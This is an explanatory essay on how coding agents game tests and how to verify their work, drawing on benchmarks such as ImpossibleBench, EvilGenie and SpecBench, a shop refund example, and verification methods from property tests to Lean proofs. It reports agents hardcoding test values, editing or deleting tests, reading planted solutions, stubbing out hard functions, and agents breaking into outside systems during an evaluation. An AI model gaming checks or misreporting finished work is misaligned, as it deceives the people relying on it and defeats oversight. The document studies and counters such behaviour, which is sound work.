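A wrong change can pass the tests because it contains an ordinary mistake that no test covers, because the agent wrote code just to pass the tests, or because the agent altered them. The test report looks the same whichever of these happened. For example, the tests for the shop's 200-euro refund limit might be the owner's three cases, which the agent can read. In the third, a refund of 100 euros needs a manager's approval because the shop has already refunded 150 on the same order, so the total exceeds the limit.

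In an honest but incomplete solution, the function correctly adds the earlier refunds to the new one and compares the total with 200. But the agent overlooked that the shop sometimes refunds in store credit, and the refund page passes only the card refunds to the function. All three tests pass, but an employee can still exceed the limit by combining card and store credit refunds.

The agent could also fit the code to the visible tests:

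```python
def needs_manager(already, new):
    if already == 150 and new == 100:   # the values in the test
        return True
    return new > 200
```

All three tests pass again, but with 150 euros already refunded, a new refund of 90 goes through without a manager.

Finally, the agent could interfere with the tests. It writes a function that checks only `new > 200`, and the third test fails. The agent then changes that test to expect that no manager is needed, so the report again shows three passes.

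Fitted code and interference are forms of test gaming, which means making tests pass without doing the task. Many papers call it reward hacking. The term describes what happened in the run, whatever the reason. A reviewer can find the fitted code by reading the function, and the interference by comparing the old and new test files. The store credit mistake is harder to find, because someone has to think of a case that the agent didn't consider and the tests don't cover.

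### Seven kinds of shortcut

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba sorted the shortcuts its own model took in training runs into seven categories. The tasks came from real GitHub pull requests, and an automated review labelled the runs. The examples below are from the shop.

| Category | Example | Share of runs (percent) | Share of those runs that passed (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
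| Visible-test overfitting | The code gives the right answer only for the amounts in the tests. | 30.00 | 51.62 |
| Test-oracle tampering | The agent changes the expected delivery fee in a test. | 3.69 | 47.29 |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | The agent changes the test settings so that the slow refund tests don't run. | 8.25 | 41.47 |
| Evaluator-aware patching | The agent keeps a useless function because it guesses that a hidden test calls it. | 8.78 | 56.39 |
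| Repository-history mining | The agent searches old commits for a version of the fix. | 21.11 | 56.55 |
| External fix lookup | The agent searches the web for the exact title of the bug report. | 7.03 | 61.69 |
| Solution artifact retrieval | The agent copies the finished fix from a published pull request. | 4.32 | 72.34 |

The behaviors in the last three categories are often good practice in ordinary work. For example, a developer who finds that someone has already fixed the bug should normally use that fix. These behaviors count as shortcuts here because the tasks were meant to train the model to find the fix itself. For a team with its own project, the first three categories matter most.

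Most of these behaviours were associated with a pass rate below the 59.99 percent average for all runs. Only the two kinds of outside help were associated with a higher rate. The Qwen Team credits its precautions, such as removing later commits from the project history, for the lower rates. Agents probably also turn to shortcuts on tasks they are already failing.

An attempt to game the tests doesn't always affect the result. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding model, records separately whether an agent attempted a shortcut and whether the attempt could have changed its score. For example, weakening a test has no effect on the score if the grader later restores the original. The attempt still matters, because the same agent may work on a project where nobody restores the tests.

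### Why selecting on test results favours shortcuts

Companies often train coding models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program runs the tests, and training makes the behaviour in passing attempts more likely. If a shortcut passes the tests, training makes the model more likely to use it again, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

A simplified example shows how fast this can go. Suppose 5 percent of a model's attempts use a shortcut that always passes, and 40 percent of the other attempts pass. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 with the shortcut and 380 without it pass, so the shortcut accounts for 12 percent of the passes. If the next version of the model reproduces the mix among the passing attempts, the share rises to 25 percent after the second round, 45 percent after the third and 67 percent after the fourth. With s as the share of attempts that use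 the shortcut and q as the pass rate of the others, each round gives:

new share = s / (s + (1 − s)q)

In real training, honest attempts also improve, which raises q and slows this growth. The shortcut has the greatest advantage when honest attempts rarely pass, because the task is hard or the tests are faulty. If every honest solution fails the tests, q is zero and training can reward only shortcuts.

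The Qwen Team compared training with and without a monitor that looked for shortcuts in the full record of each run. The monitor checked commands, network access, Git operations and edited files, and lowered the reward when it found a suspicious pattern. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench, with the last row added up from the other two:

| Share of runs (percent) | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
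|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| All passes | 68.79 | 61.09 |

Someone who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although it solved far fewer tasks without a detected shortcut. The comparison is biased towards the monitor, because the same monitor was used both in training and to detect shortcuts in the results. Any shortcut it missed would count as a legitimate pass. The Qwen Team tried to limit this by having another agent review samples of runs and add new patterns during training.

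Selection can have this effect without any training. Some scaffolds generate many versions of a program and keep the one that passes the most visible tests. If one version does the task imperfectly and another only fits the tests, the scaffold will keep the second.

### SpecBench and what its gap measures

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set out to measure test gaming on large programs. Their 30 tasks range from a reader for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference solution, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each for a single feature. The held-out tests combine those features. In the database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The measure is simple:

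gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but much lower on the held-out tests. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points with each of three search methods.

The largest gaps occurred on the largest programs. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the value that only one run in ten exceeds, and the line rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so the line doesn't reliably predict the gap on any single task.

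The most extreme program was a "compiler" that compiled nothing and instead looked up stored copies of the expected outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones, but the search method selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

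Zhao and colleagues' own results suggest that much of the gap isn't caused by gaming, though they treat any positive gap as a sign of it. When they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most common failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't handle columns from a joined table. A human programmer short of time could make the same mistake, and Zhao and colleagues say the agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests here.

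SpecBench also reports results for a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision for another project. The compiler wasn't developed against SpecBench's visible tests, so it couldn't have been built to game them, yet it passed 97.8 percent of those and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Almost all of the 14.5-point gap came from tests that use invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. The held-out suite had 61 of these tests, while the visible tests covered only features of valid programs. At least for this task, a gap of that size can come from differences between the two sets of tests, without any gaming.

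Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as weaker models gaming the tests more, but the same pattern would appear if the held-out tests were harder and weaker models were worse at combining features. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible suite, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. Running the same agents on the specification alone would help separate the explanations, because any remaining gap couldn't come from fitting code to visible tests.

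Three of the four SpecBench authors also helped develop AIDE, one of the search methods compared. The results don't obviously favor AIDE. It had the best held-out score with Codex, but it had the largest gap with another agent, OpenCode, and it also selected the lookup table. An independent team should still repeat the ranking of search methods before anyone relies on it.

A 40-point gap is a problem for the person delegating the work, whatever its cause, because the visible tests greatly overstate how much of the program works. The remedy does depend on the cause. If features fail in combination, the agent needs tests that combine them. If the code stores answers, adding more visible tests of the same kind may only lead the agent to store more answers.

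A slightly lower score on held-out data is very weak evidence that an agent gamed its tests. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, most runs scored at least slightly worse on held-out data. The runs that a model judged to be gamed had larger drops, but the judge had seen the held-out scores, which may have influenced its judgments.

### Contradictory tests and small puzzles

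To separate test gaming from honest failures, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. The tasks come from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, with the tests changed to contradict the description. For example, a test might expect 3 where the right answer is 2. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test is wrong, so any pass counts as test gaming.

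GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value in the tests had been changed to a wrong one, but only 2.9 percent of the contest problems changed in the same way. These passes show that agents didn't follow clear instructions, though an agent may have taken the test as better evidence of what the user wanted. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 argued that the behaviour required by a wrong test preserved backward compatibility, and a model checking the run for cheating accepted the argument.

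Most real tasks can be solved honestly, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and left the test files where the agent could read and edit them. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex with GPT-5 wrote answers for specific tests into its code in 0.7 percent of cases, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 2.1 percent. On the nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, the rates were 44.4 and 33.3 percent, respectively. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the difference fits the fact that faulty tests leave shortcuts as the only way to pass.

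Claude Code also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on 20.7 percent of the problems with sound tests. Such a program might compute the correct answer for small inputs but return 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually right. The researchers counted these separately from reward hacking, since they may be the best the agent could do in ten minutes. Such a program would be an honest, incomplete solution if the agent explained the limitation, but presenting it as finished misleads the user, whether or not the agent could have done better.

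Gabor and colleagues then compared ways of detecting test gaming. A model that read the problem and the submitted code did very well in the clear cases, where GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no gaming that the researchers knew of. But they had only 12 confirmed cases and read only a sample of the solutions that no method had flagged.

Held-out tests added little. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and four of those were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones.

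These results seem to contradict SpecBench, where held-out tests revealed large problems that the visible tests had missed. The results differ partly because the EvilGenie team made its held-out set by randomly removing up to ten of a problem's existing tests, which miss much the same problems as the tests that remain. The SpecBench team wrote its held-out tests to check combinations that the visible tests left out.

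Model judges also have more trouble with larger programs. A model can read a complete solution to a contest problem and check whether it contains stored answers. In a program of 50,000 lines, the fault may lie in how two distant parts work together, and a judge looking for cheating may find nothing suspicious. Zhong and colleagues found that model judges detected 86 to 89 percent of the gamed solutions to contest problems, but only 42 to 65 percent of those on SWE-bench tasks, which involve larger projects.

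### Rates for recent models

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four mid-2026 models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2) on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models gamed 78 to 100 percent of the tasks on ImpossibleBench and at most 2 percent on EvilGenie. A model's "reward hacking rate" is therefore meaningful only alongside the definition of reward hacking and the kind of task.

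The researchers also built their own test from 89 coding and command-line tasks. They placed a folder with the reference solution and the grading tests among the agent's files, and recorded whether the agent accessed them.

| Model | No instruction (percent of tasks) | General warning against unintended solutions (percent of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 |
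| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 |

The count is reliable because it is recorded automatically, but it includes every run in which the agent read the files, whatever it did afterward. The notice in the folder explained what the files were for and didn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. That run counts the same as one in which an agent silently copies the solution. The rates under the general warning are more informative, although they still don't measure how often the agent used what it had read.

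AI companies publish their own rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Gabor and colleagues quote Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On tasks that Anthropic considers prone to shortcuts, the older Claude Sonnet 4 failed the held-out tests 5 percent of the time, and an automated classifier flagged it 14 percent of the time. For Sonnet 4.5, both rates were 1 percent. Gabor and colleagues couldn't tell whether these percentages refer to all runs or only to those that had passed the visible tests, and Anthropic gave no data on the classifier's accuracy. The drop between models is easier to trust than the rates themselves, because Anthropic applied the same measures to both.

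Researchers also disagree about which tasks agents are most likely to game. Roth and colleagues found more gaming on tasks that took the models longer, while Zhong and colleagues found more on the impossible versions of easy tasks. An agent that can't solve a task has more reason to look at a reference solution. On an easy task with a wrong test, an agent may quickly notice that the test contradicts the task and have plenty of time left to work around it.

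### Countermeasures

Protecting the test files stops agents from gaming the tests by editing them. Zhong and colleagues gave agents read-only tests and restored the originals before scoring. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, because the Claude models gamed these tasks mainly by editing tests. It helped less with the OpenAI models, which more often wrote code that treated the tests as special cases. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) base their grading system on the general rule that the grader must be kept where the agent cannot write.

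Hiding all the tests reduced successful gaming to almost zero in ImpossibleBench, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they had lost the feedback from the tests. A compromise is to show the agent some tests and hold back others. The held-out tests should cover situations or combinations of features that the visible ones lack, because a random selection is likely to have the same gaps. For the refund limit, the owner could hold back a test in which one order gets both a card refund and store credit. If she tells the agent exactly how that test failed and asks it to try again, the test is no longer held out, and she needs a new one for the final check.

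A change to a test file deserves a closer look, but it isn't proof of gaming. In EvilGenie, Gemini deleted the test script in six cases, apparently to tidy up, and its solution was correct each time. An agent may also be right that a test is wrong. The reviewer can settle whether it is by asking for a reason outside the code, as with any changed expected value.

Agents also need an acceptable option when a task can't be done as described. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging the task for a person. On the tasks whose tests contradicted each other, this option reduced GPT-5's gaming rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the ordinary tasks fell slightly.

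In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested this idea on newer models. She used the nine EvilGenie problems with faulty tests and gave some agents a tool for reporting the fault, a written policy against editing tests or storing answers, or both. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition.

| What the agent received | Runs with test gaming (percent) |
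|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6 |
| One line in the prompt against gaming | 16.9 |
| The reporting tool | 15.0 |
| The written policy | 9.7 |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3 |

With both, six of the eight models completely stopped gaming the tests. The remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. The share of problems solved didn't fall, and neither the cost nor the length of the runs changed noticeably. Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault, so the owner of the tests would have known what to repair.

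The size of the effect is less certain than it looks in the table, because the experiment used only nine contest problems and Gomez had left out six other models that rarely gamed the tests to begin with. The description of the tool also told the agents that reporting is always better than gaming, so the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from that of the advice. Gomez also counted a run as gamed if the agent edited a test file, even when its solution was correct. This was the case in 70 of the roughly 190 gamed runs across the four conditions other than the single prompt line. Even so, a reporting tool and a one-page policy take almost no effort to add, and the result points in the same direction as ImpossibleBench's.

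The need for a way out also arises outside experiments. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gomez, some of the agents' tasks were impossible as set up, and OpenAI's review lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns.

The wording of instructions can greatly change how often an agent games its tests, but the effect varies. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 gamed the tests in 92 percent of cases under a loose prompt and 1 percent under one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The loose prompt had already forbidden editing the tests, so the added instruction to stop accounted for most of the drop. On the SWE-bench tasks, the stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

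Specific instructions work better than general ones, but they can only rule out shortcuts that the person writing them has thought of. In the experiment by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the planted files when the prompt included an instruction not to access solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened them on 16.3 percent of tasks when the prompt included an instruction not to read the folder, which it identified by name.

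Asking the agent to check itself for gaming is unreliable. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. In 78.5 percent of cases, the program ran faster in isolation but brought no gain in realistic use. That share fell to 59.1 percent when the agents reviewed their work after every apparent improvement, but on a second set of tasks it rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent with the same kind of review.

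For the refund task, where the agent already can't change the owner's policy tests, she can keep the store credit test out of its reach and add this to the instructions:

```
The task description decides what is correct.
Do not write code that recognises particular test values.
If a test contradicts the description, or you cannot pass it
without breaking the description, stop. Leave the test as it
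is and explain the conflict in REPORT.md.
An unfinished task with a clear report is acceptable.
```

The wording draws on the stricter prompt in ImpossibleBench and on Gomez's policy, but neither study tested these exact lines. If a report arrives, someone should read it before the agent runs again, because another attempt against the same faulty test leaves the agent with the same choice between failing and gaming. Extra attempts can also increase gaming. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback, the gaming rate on tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33 to 38 percent, while the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent.

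## Checks that do not rely on the agent's own tests

An agent that omits store credit from the refund code will probably omit it from its tests too. Tan and colleagues found such shared mistakes nearly twice as often as chance would predict. Blocking the agent from editing the tests doesn't solve this, because a locked test can still pass faulty code, as the 50-euro test did with the repair `total > 49`. Anthropic's training material advises developers to commit a test before the repair and lock it, but overstates the result by calling such a test "proof the bug is gone".

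The checks below use a source other than the agent's own tests to establish what the code should do. End-to-end tests need a running system, property tests need a rule that must always hold, differential tests need an older or simpler program to compare against, and formal proof needs a precise specification.

### End-to-end tests

An end-to-end test operates the whole system as a user would. For refunds, it starts the shop with a disposable database, connects it to the payment provider's test account, and sends the same requests as an employee's browser. It then checks what the provider has recorded:

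```python
def test_second_refund_waits_for_manager(shop, provider):
    order = shop.buy(euros=300)
    shop.refund(order, euros=150, user="anna")
    shop.refund(order, euros=100, user="anna")
    assert provider.refunded(order) == 150
    shop.approve(order, user="ben")
    assert provider.refunded(order) == 250
```

This test fails if one part of the shop counts in cents and another in euros, or if only the web page enforces the 200-euro limit. Unit tests with a fake payment service can pass in both cases. But this test follows a single path, so it still passes if the shop requires approval at exactly 200 euros instead of only above 200, or if the shop ignores store credit.

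The best-known recommendation of these tests for agents comes from a company describing its own product. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90 percent of the Claude Code team's code. He recommends property, differential and especially end-to-end tests, which he calls "difficult to fool". The team gives its agents tools to start and operate the application, and a list of features with the result a user should see for each. The advice is sensible, but Osmani gives no defect rates with and without these tests. Cognition, which sells the agent Devin, describes a similar practice in *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale* (Pesok, 2026). Devin operates a computer in the cloud to check changes such as a Slack integration.

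End-to-end tests are slower and flakier than unit tests. Osmani warns that a flaky test trains the agent to run it again instead of fixing the code. A few tests of the most important paths are therefore better than hundreds. The agent can write the test steps, but the amounts and expected results should come from the owner's policy.

### Property tests

A property is a statement that must hold for every valid input, for example that the refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. A library generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. In Python, the usual library is Hypothesis:

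```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

cents = st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=50_000)

@given(paid=cents, requests=st.lists(cents))
def test_never_refunds_more_than_paid(paid, requests):
    order = Order(paid)
    for amount in requests:
        order.refund(amount, approved_by="manager")
    assert order.refunded <= paid
```

Suppose the code compares each refund separately with the amount paid. Hypothesis might first find a failure with seven large refunds. It would then look for simpler inputs that still fail, typically ending with an order of 1 cent and two refunds of 1 cent each. Osmani points out in *Agentic Verification* (2026) that this saves the agent from working through a large random input.

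Osmani also lists properties that apply to most projects. Encoding a value and decoding it should return the original, repeating a request should have the same effect as making it once, and a fast version of a function should return the same results as a slow, simple one. After Trae's repair, Django's `urlize` could no longer read the codes that `escape` produced, which violates the first property.

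A property test misses any fault that leaves the property true. A shop that refuses every refund never pays out too much, so it passes the test above. The owner would need to test a second property, that the shop sends the exact amount of any approved refund that is no larger than what the customer paid.

Anthropic has built an agent that writes property tests for existing Python code. It reads the code and documentation, proposes properties, writes tests in Hypothesis and runs them. When a test fails, the agent considers whether it has found a bug or written a bad test. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, ran the agent on 100 popular packages and reviewed a sample of its bug reports by hand. They found that 56 percent of these reports described real bugs, and that 32 percent described bugs they would have reported to the maintainers. In NumPy, a numerical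 library, the agent found that a function that should return only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. Agents can find bugs this way in widely used code, but someone has to check the reports, because nearly half of those reviewed were false alarms.

### How many random inputs are enough

If a fault affects a fraction f of the inputs that the generator produces, the chance that it escapes N independent inputs is:

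(1 − f)ᴺ

| Inputs tested | f = 1 in 100 | f = 1 in 1,000 | f = 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 percent | 90 percent | 99.8 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.004 percent | 37 percent | 98 percent |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 0.7 percent | 90 percent |

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, which is too few to reliably find a fault that affects one input in a thousand. As a rule of thumb, if a fault affects a fraction f of inputs, a test needs about 3/f inputs to have a 95 percent chance of finding it, or about 3,000 in this case.

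The last column shows the owner's situation if the shop wrongly asks for approval at exactly 200 euros and the test picks a single amount between 1 cent and 500 euros, each equally likely. Only one of the 50,000 possible amounts reveals the fault. Testing 199.99, 200.00 and 200.01 finds it at once, so the inputs should always include known limits.

Faults that require structured inputs are even harder to find. Suppose a fault in a program that reads text appears only after a particular eight-letter keyword, and the generator produces random strings of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so 100 billion attempts would miss the fault 62 percent of the time. If the generator produces only capital letters, f is zero and no number of attempts will find the fault. The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. Coverage-guided fuzzing makes them dependent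 by keeping any input that reaches new code and altering it further, which can find a keyword piece by piece.

### Differential tests and the C compiler

A differential test runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results. If the owner asks an agent to rewrite the delivery code without changing its behaviour, the test can be short:

```python
@given(total=st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=20_000))
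def test_new_fee_matches_old(total):
    assert new_fee(total) == old_fee(total)
```

Nobody has to work out the expected fees, so the test can use thousands of random orders or a sample of real ones. The test finds changes that nobody thought to look for, but not mistakes that both programs make. If the old function wrongly charges for delivery at exactly 50 euros, a rewrite that copies the mistake will pass, and a correct one will fail if the test tries that amount. Osmani recommends keeping a list of approved differences for such cases, and removing irrelevant differences, such as extra spaces, before comparing the outputs.

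Agents at Anthropic relied on this kind of comparison to build a C compiler. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, without internet access, for just under $20,000. At first each agent worked on a different failing test, but when they started to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes.

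Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established compiler, for comparison:

1. A program picked most of the kernel's files at random and compiled them with GCC. The new compiler handled the rest.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files that the new compiler had handled.
3. If it didn't, the program compiled some of those files with GCC as well and tried again, which narrowed down the search.

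The agents could now work on different bugs. Some files failed only in pairs, so Carlini had to add a search for such pairs. The finished compiler built a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99 percent of the tests in most of the compiler test suites he tried. But it still called GCC for one part of the startup code on ordinary PC processors, and new features often broke old ones.

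Outsiders then tested the new compiler with random programs from Csmith and YARPGen, two C program generators from computer scientist John Regehr's research group. YARPGen can predict what each of its programs should print, while testers using Csmith have to compare the outputs of different compilers. Regehr (2026) reports that the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. At the Csmith rate, 20 random programs would have had a 95 percent chance of revealing a fault. Random programs mix many language features, which is probably why they exposed faults that the much larger test suites had missed.

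Regehr ran YARPGen in a loop, reduced each failing program to a few lines, and had OpenAI's Codex fix the bug. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs produced no error, and neither did about 200,000 Csmith programs, although none of the fixes had used Csmith. He describes most of the bugs as the kind someone would make by implementing C without reading its standard closely. Codex went badly wrong once, when a carelessly reduced program contained code whose result the C standard leaves undefined. Two correct compilers may disagree on such code, so the difference wasn't a bug.

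If a run of 200,000 programs finds no faults, that suggests, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in about 67,000 programs *of that kind* would reveal one. It is much weaker evidence about other programs. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) note that when Csmith seemed to have stopped finding bugs in GCC and the LLVM compiler project, other techniques still found many. Biases in the programs Csmith generated had left parts of the compilers untested.

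*A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) examined whether faults found with artificial programs matter in practice, using a mature compiler. Almost half of the bugs it sampled affected the compiled form of some real software package, but together they caused only two failures in the packages' own tests. That is reassuring for a compiler with years of use, but the new compiler had no such history, and its bugs involved basic conversions between types of numbers.

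### The Bun port

The largest documented case of agents reusing an older program's tests is the port of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, which Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He used an unreleased Claude model for the port, so this is a company's account of its own product.

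Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Its stability problems were mostly small memory leaks and, occasionally, crashes. Rust's rules prevent many such errors. Sumner, the only supervising engineer, ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 agents at once. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices, according to Bun, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He had the agents translate each file as literally as possible, rather than improve the design, so that the new version could be compared with the old one.

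Bun's existing tests were written in TypeScript and ran Bun from the outside. The agents didn't have to translate them, so a misunderstanding of the Zig code couldn't affect the tests. On Linux alone, the suite had 60,624 tests and made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all platforms. No test was skipped or deleted, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running. This matters because the agents had earlier replaced difficult functions with empty ones when asked to get the code to compile.

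The tests could establish that the new version behaved as expected in the cases they covered, which is strong evidence for a port. They couldn't cover everything that users relied on. By July, the team knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. Three of them show what the tests had missed:

- **Code that disappears.** A line in the Zig version checked a result and, in the same expression, added a file to a list. The literal Rust translation looks almost the same, but Rust removes that kind of check from release builds, and the addition to the list went with it. Debug builds worked, so testing only those couldn't reveal the fault.
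- **A limit that only large projects reach.** An agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the old code could use 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that.
- **An unusual input.** The old code ignored a stray last byte in one type of text, while the new code crashed.

A test could also fail because the code had improved. One test gave Bun a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep and passed only if Bun reported an error. The Rust version used less memory for this task and read the file without an error, so the test failed.

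An outside comparison by Prisma, which runs a hosting service on Bun, supports the claim that the port fixed old problems. Prisma describes a script that exposed a memory leak. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds on the old version, but peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. Prisma's evidence covers only faults it already knew about.

More defects appeared after the general release in August 2026. The release notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), list at least 15 fixes for regressions in 1.4.0. One regression made web requests with a timeout of four seconds or less time out too early, and another broke a common way of deleting folders. The notes don't show which regressions came from the port, and any of them could have come from the many new features or the fixes for over 2,900 issues in Bun 1.4. Without a comparable port by people,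 it's impossible to tell whether the agents made more or fewer mistakes than people would have.

The team has since started round-the-clock fuzzing of all of Bun's parsers, which read code and configuration files. By July, 100 billion runs had led to around 15 proposed fixes, even though every test in the suite had passed.

### Formal proof

A formal proof shows that a program meets a specification for every possible input, so the arithmetic of random inputs no longer applies. The developer states the specification in a mathematical language, someone or something writes a proof, and a small program checks each step. Here is the refund limit in Lean, one such language, with amounts in cents:

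```lean
def needsManager (earlier request : Nat) : Bool :=
  decide (earlier + request > 20000)

theorem limit_rule (earlier request : Nat) :
    needsManager earlier request = true
      ↔ earlier + request > 20000 := by
  simp [needsManager]
```

The theorem states that the function requires a manager exactly when the total exceeds 200 euros. It cannot be proved for the code from the previous section that recognised the test's own amounts. But a proof would not expose the store credit mistake, because that mistake is in what the refund page passes to the function.

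A specification can also be empty. This one looks official, and Lean would accept a proof of it:

```lean
theorem approval_is_decided (earlier request : Nat) :
    needsManager earlier request = true
      ∨ needsManager earlier request = false
```

A theorem is worthless if it holds for any function that answers yes or no, including one that never asks for a manager. It is just as worthless if its assumptions contradict each other, because no input can meet them all and the conclusion never has to hold. A reviewer can catch either problem by replacing the function with an obviously wrong one and checking whether the proof still goes through. The reviewer should also run Lean's `#print axioms` command to see whether the proof has a gap or depends on an assumption that the agent added.

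Compilers provide the best-known evidence of what proof can and can't do. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs found with Csmith. Every compiler tested produced wrong code, including CompCert, whose core has a machine-checked proof. CompCert's bugs were in parts that the proof didn't cover, or came from an incomplete specification. For example, the specification of one processor's instructions left out the maximum size of a number, so CompCert could produce instructions that the processor couldn't represent. After the developers fixed the bugs, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more wrong code. The other compilers all had bugs in their equivalent of the part that CompCert's proof covered.

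Language models have made such proofs much easier to attempt. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The three sets of tasks differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the languages, and newer models probably do better. If an agent also writes the specification, instead of receiving it as these models did, a person has to check that it matches what the shop needs, as carefully as they would check an expected value in a test.

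Proving the code correct would take far more work than it is worth for most of the shop. It makes sense for a small piece of code whose rule rarely changes and whose failures are expensive, such as the calculation of how much can still be refunded.

### A second model as a reviewer

Asking another model to review the work is much easier than writing a specification. In the Bun port, one agent wrote each change and at least two others looked for faults in it. According to Sumner, the reviewers received only the changed lines, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught several serious memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, but both they and the tests missed the 19 regressions. Sumner doesn't report how many faults the reviewers caught in total, so their detection rate is unknown.

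Two reviewers together catch fewer faults than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Suppose each misses 20 percent of faults. If their misses were independent, only 4 percent of faults would get past both. But suppose 80 percent of the faults are easy and each reviewer misses 5 percent of those, while the other 20 percent are hard and each misses 80 percent of those. Each reviewer still misses 20 percent overall, but 13 percent of faults get past both, even if the two never communicate.

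Human programmers also make correlated mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran them on a million random inputs. More than one version failed on 1,255 of these inputs, far more than if the mistakes had been independent.

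Language models may share more errors than these students did, since their training data overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were mostly multiple-choice questions, so the figure doesn't carry over to code review, but the result is still a reason not to treat agreement between two models as confirmation.

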